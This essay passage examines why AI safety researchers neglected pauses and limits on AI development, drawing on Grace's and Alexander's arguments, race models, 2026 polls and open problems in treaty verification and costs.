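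Funding for work on limits is harder to count, because a grant for "AI governance" can pay for that work or for almost anything else. Scott Alexander's 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* gave a discouraging picture of progress on draft rules. When he asked people in AI policy what the plan was, they told him that somebody else was probably working on it, or that it might be a secret.

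Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, wrote as an insider in December 2022 that plans to slow AI down had "historically been dismissed and ignored" among people worried about extinction from AI (*Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace, 2022). She mocked what she saw as a double standard. In her telling, people had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superhuman AI. When that proved too hard, they refused to consider stopping others from building a bad one, because it would mean coordinating too many people.

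Grace acknowledged that she had only "a one-person window" into a large community, and that conversations in Washington might be different. She also granted that people had considered steering research towards safer kinds of AI, or agreeing to slow down at some later stage, but she thought work on slowing AI now, under that name, was missing. She tentatively guessed that a slowdown was a good idea, but her main claim was that people should think about it before rejecting it.

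Alexander's post links to two earlier posts that make the same complaint as Grace. But these writers were all describing roughly one community, so their accounts don't explain why experts in arms control or drug regulation, who knew far more about restricting technologies, hadn't taken up the subject either. Many of those experts had probably never heard a serious case for limiting new AI systems.

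### The belief that restriction was impossible

Many researchers didn't study limits because they thought limits couldn't work. Grace quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of MIRI, who argued in 2022 that people can't simply decide not to build AGI, because suitable chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading. Even if every leading developer held back, he wrote, they would only gain time unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. Three years later, MIRI published a draft treaty that would restrict progress in both.

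Grace replies that people hold technologies back all the time, often with serious harm. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although about 500,000 people a year were dying of the infection worldwide. Even without a ban, people can be slow to pursue valuable things. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

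These cases are evidence against the idea that economic forces always prevail. They are weaker evidence about AI, because AI companies already earn billions from current systems while developing the next ones, and no company in 1930 was in that position with penicillin.

She also suspects that people have a bad habit of treating any force that isn't zero as unlimited. Someone with this habit treats a temporary delay as no delay at all, and a rule that would miss some dangerous projects as worthless. Sotala and Yampolskiy's verdict on relinquishment fits this description quite well, because they rejected temporary bans along with permanent ones.

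Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the same researchers thought alignment was extraordinarily hard and still worked on it for years. When Alexander told AI policy people that a deal with China sounded very hard, they asked whether it was harder than technical alignment, and he conceded the point. The belief that limits are infeasible also tends to confirm itself, because nobody can judge whether a limit is feasible until someone has designed one.

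A better version of this explanation is that nobody knew what to restrict. *Advanced AI Governance* lists ten proposed routes to advanced AI, including simulated evolution, copying the human brain in software, and giving a system a robot body to learn from. A compute cap makes sense mainly if developers reach advanced AI by training ever larger models, and someone drafting a cap in 2013 would have been guessing that they would. That was a good reason to neglect the option until about 2020, when GPT-3 made the case for scaling much stronger.

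### Fear of losing to a rival

The race objection put many people off this option before they worked out its details. Alexander asked readers whether they would rather have OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048, using dates he made up. He worried that a campaign to shame AI companies would hurt the ones most capable of shame, which in 2022 he thought were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

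Grace objected that people called the situation a race without checking whether it was one. In one of her simple games, two players have ten units each and choose whether to build AI, which costs one unit. If only one builds and the world survives, the builder takes everything the other has. But if anyone builds, there is some chance that both lose everything. When that chance is 50%, each player does best by copying the other. Under the same payoffs, building is always the better choice below 45% and never above 90%, so the game is a true arms race only when the chance is below 45%.

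In a more detailed model, Grace found that a player can do best by putting everything into safety, even though this gives up all hope of finishing first. In this scenario, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, a rival is racing at full speed, and half the value of any safety work carries over to the rival's system. Making the likely winner half safe is then worth more than a 50% chance of winning unsafely. Grace doesn't think her models are very good, but she argues that the intuition for racing rested on even less.

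Fear of a rival is a reasonable objection to stopping alone, but it is an odd reason not to study joint limits. Fear of the Soviet Union was one of the main reasons Americans studied arms control. Grace also noticed that people who said "we" would lose a race usually meant the United States or the AI safety community, as if nobody else could act. If the United States would slow down were it not for China, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down.

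### Friends, employers and reputations

Alexander compares AI safety to a world where oil companies and environmental activists all belonged to one happy "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. Two of the largest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI. Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder, had written about superintelligence in his doctoral thesis. OpenAI researchers who wanted more caution left to found Anthropic, which raised $580 million, most of it from people who found its safety pitch convincing. A researcher who campaigned against building frontier models could expect to upset friends and perhaps lose access to the newest models or a future job.

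These ties surely had some influence, but MIRI sold no AI models and still did little work on limits for years. Working at an AI company doesn't always keep people quiet, either. Many employees of the leading AI companies signed the July 2026 statement on pacing, including, according to Fortune (2026), Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. But by then senior executives were signing it too, and it called only for the tools needed to slow down, so it is weak evidence of what a junior researcher would have risked by asking for a ban in 2016.

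Others worried about alienating the much larger number of AI researchers who worked on neither safety nor policy. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher whom Grace quotes, predicted that a push for restrictive regulation would fail, and that AI researchers would come to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Alexander thought AI researchers might come to see them the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Grace adds that the phrase "slow down AI" made some people think of sabotage or terrorism, though it could equally mean lobbying laboratories to agree on when to pause.

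She answered that many AI researchers were worried themselves. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% to 10% chance that AI would destroy humanity. She also rejected the common description of such a campaign as "defecting" against friends, arguing that nobody has a right to endanger the world, so asking people to be careful doesn't violate their rights. And if the safety community couldn't risk a quarrel, people outside it could still do the work.

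Events since then mostly support her. Yoshua Bengio signed the 2023 pause letter, and by 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist hoped that slowdowns would become common. There has been some hostility, as Jensen Huang's remarks about Amodei show, but no general break between safety researchers and the rest of the field. People in 2015 couldn't have known that, and a small group that depended on goodwill had some reason to avoid a fight. It had less reason to avoid studying pauses, since researchers can work out how a pause would end without demanding one.

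### The benefits, and problems a researcher can solve alone

Some people didn't want limits to work because they hoped for the benefits of AI. Grace describes the disappointment of dying just before safe AI could have offered a very long life. Others, such as the philosopher Nick Beckstead in 2015, thought developing AI faster might be safer, because AI could help against other dangers.

These are serious arguments against delay, but they explain why people opposed it better than why so little was written about it, since people normally respond to a serious disagreement by writing about both sides. The arguments also apply mainly to a halt to all AI. Grace thought narrower systems could still do a lot for medicine and longevity, although she noted that others disagreed.

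The appeal of technical work is better documented. A mathematician can start on value learning with a whiteboard and have something to publish within a year. Designing a treaty seems to require lawyers, chip engineers and diplomats, and then governments willing to listen. Everitt and colleagues offered design ideas for every problem in their 2018 review except the one about society. Grace also mentions the intellectual pleasure of understanding minds well enough to build new ones.

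Even so, one person could have done much of this work without a data centre or inside information. Finke worked from the published terms of old treaties, and Gan from a small economic model. Who had joined the field probably mattered more. Computer scientists and philosophers chose problems they had the training to solve, and for a long time the field had few other people.

### Waiting for an alarm

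Governments often restrict a technology only after something frightening happens. *Advanced AI Governance* cites strong public reactions to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and to COVID-19, and notes that activists won a de facto European moratorium on genetically modified crops in the late 1990s by responding to "trigger events". Without such an event, campaigners can struggle to get even natural allies to listen. In the mid-2000s, an effort to put "killer robots" on the humanitarian disarmament agenda failed because they seemed too speculative.

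AI politics fits this pattern. The 2023 letter came shortly after GPT-4, and Sanders and Casar presented their bill as a response to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Research fits it less well. Grace had been arguing about slowdowns for many months before her essay, so she must have started before ChatGPT appeared, and MIRI published its draft treaty eight months before the break-in. An alarm can lead legislators to consider a plan, but only if someone has already written one.

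*Advanced AI Governance* describes a review of nearly 100 environmental issues in which people had called for precaution. The review found that people often waited for more certainty because they feared a false alarm, even though false alarms were rare and the evidence was already good enough to act on. These cases are an imperfect guide to AI because they involve environmental harms that people could often measure. In other cases, people acted too soon. Lawyers rushed to regulate weather modification, for example, but it took far longer to arrive than they expected.

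### Was the neglect deserved?

One defence of the neglect is that researchers had better things to do, even if limits might have worked. If they could double the speed of safety research more easily than they could halve the speed of AI progress, they should have worked on safety research, which would also have made them fewer enemies. Alexander thought the case for turning against the companies was "pretty slim" for similar reasons.

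This is fairly convincing for the early years, because the value of a delay depends on how many people use the time. If 50 people work on AI safety, a one-year delay gives the field 50 more years of work, which it could also get by hiring ten people for five years. With 2,000 people, the same delay gives 2,000 years of work, and hiring is no longer an easy substitute. The growth of safety research therefore made limits more valuable, and giving them less attention, which was sensible in 2010, could be a mistake by 2022. Grace extends the point to the whole world, which gains about eight billion person-years from a year's delay and needs to use only a tiny part of that time well.

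The defence also depends on the assumption that the next hour of work is about as valuable as the last. But the first careful paper on a neglected subject can add far more than further work on one that many people already study. Some parts of a limit, such as chip controls that could withstand a hostile state, also take years to prepare, so a government that didn't start on them until it wanted a pause would have to do without them.

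Researchers had some good reasons to set limits aside. Before about 2020, they didn't know which resource to restrict, few people were available to make use of a delay, and those few needed the goodwill of AI developers. These reasons had become much weaker by the time Grace wrote. The remaining reasons partly resulted from the neglect itself. Limits looked impossible partly because nobody had designed any, and extreme partly because few respectable people proposed them. Regulators seemed too ignorant to help, but specialists had given them little to learn from.

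### What the public would accept

Byrnes expected regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. American polls now suggest that most people like the research but want it to go more slowly. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% thought it was advancing too slowly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). YouGov (2026) put the share who thought it was too fast at 71% in May. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a figure of 64% from a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In that poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreed.

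The race with China also seems to matter less to the public than to the government. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, Associated Press, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the same poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly less than half said the same about competing with China, which is President Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown.

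The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September poll, is that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which favours pauses and pacing over relinquishment. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. But a company can meet a safety standard and still build whatever it likes, and respondents worried much more about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself.

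None of these results shows what people would give up to slow AI down. Someone who wants a slowdown might change their mind if it meant a later cancer treatment or a smaller pension fund. Many Americans also doubt the institutions that would have to run a limit. In a Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly, and Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle it well. Finke finds little data outside a few countries, such as the United States and Britain.

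Still, the claim that the public would never support limits looks wrong, at least for mild limits in the United States. Alexander had imagined a coalition of trade unions, conservatives hostile to technology, civil libertarians and campaigners against biased algorithms. The unlikely mix of people who signed the 2025 superintelligence statement came close to such a coalition.

### What is still thin in December 2026

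There is no longer a shortage of texts on this option, but few people are writing them. Al Ramiah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the concrete mechanisms for a pause "remain underdeveloped". Six of the paper's eight authors list themselves as independent, and most of its mechanisms come from a single set of proposals by MIRI researchers. Finke presented his work at a conference workshop. A group this small can write drafts and models, but it would find it much harder to supply what a government would need next.

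A state that joined the MIRI treaty would have to turn it into national law. The British draft bill is a partial model. It sets out offences, penalties and inspectors' powers in detail, but it lacks the treaty's central rule, a ceiling on training compute. Legislators would also have to decide who is guilty when a customer exceeds the ceiling on rented chips, whether owners of forbidden clusters get compensation, and how a court can try someone for publishing prohibited research without publishing it again. These are ordinary legal questions, but a treaty signed in an emergency might leave little time to answer them.

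Verification needs trials more than further proposals. Gan's model gives how often inspectors would have to catch cheating, but not how often real inspectors would catch it. A friendly government could test this by hiding training runs in its own data centres, asking a team to look for them, and publishing how often the team missed one or accused an innocent customer. Two allies could do this without an agreement with China.

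Costs are almost as uncertain. Gan had to assume a figure for monitoring. Rough arithmetic suggests that idle chips deserve more attention than inspections. Fifty inspectors at each of 100 large data centres, at $200,000 a year each, would cost $1 billion annually. At the price the MIRI drafters give for H100s, OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 would be worth around $53 billion, so leaving a tenth of it idle would tie up about $5 billion of equipment at one company. The idle share might be small, because the chips could run existing models instead. That depends on how much customers would pay for models that had stopped improving, which an economist could study now.

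The criteria for resuming development are probably the weakest part. Finke observes that people who design limits have naturally focused on the restrictions and paid little attention to how they would end. Even progress in safety research, the most relevant condition, is hard to turn into a clear test.

Researchers paid testers to spend a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful content, and no tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that allowed development to resume once "expert testers" had failed would therefore have to specify how many testers, for how long, and with what reward. Governments would disagree on these terms, because those eager to resume would prefer the first test and more nervous ones would prefer the public challenge.

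Finke suggests starting modestly, with a survey asking AI experts in the United States and China which risks worry them and which methods they would trust to deal with each. He expects contradictory answers and no clear majority, but thinks the survey might reveal some unexpected agreement.
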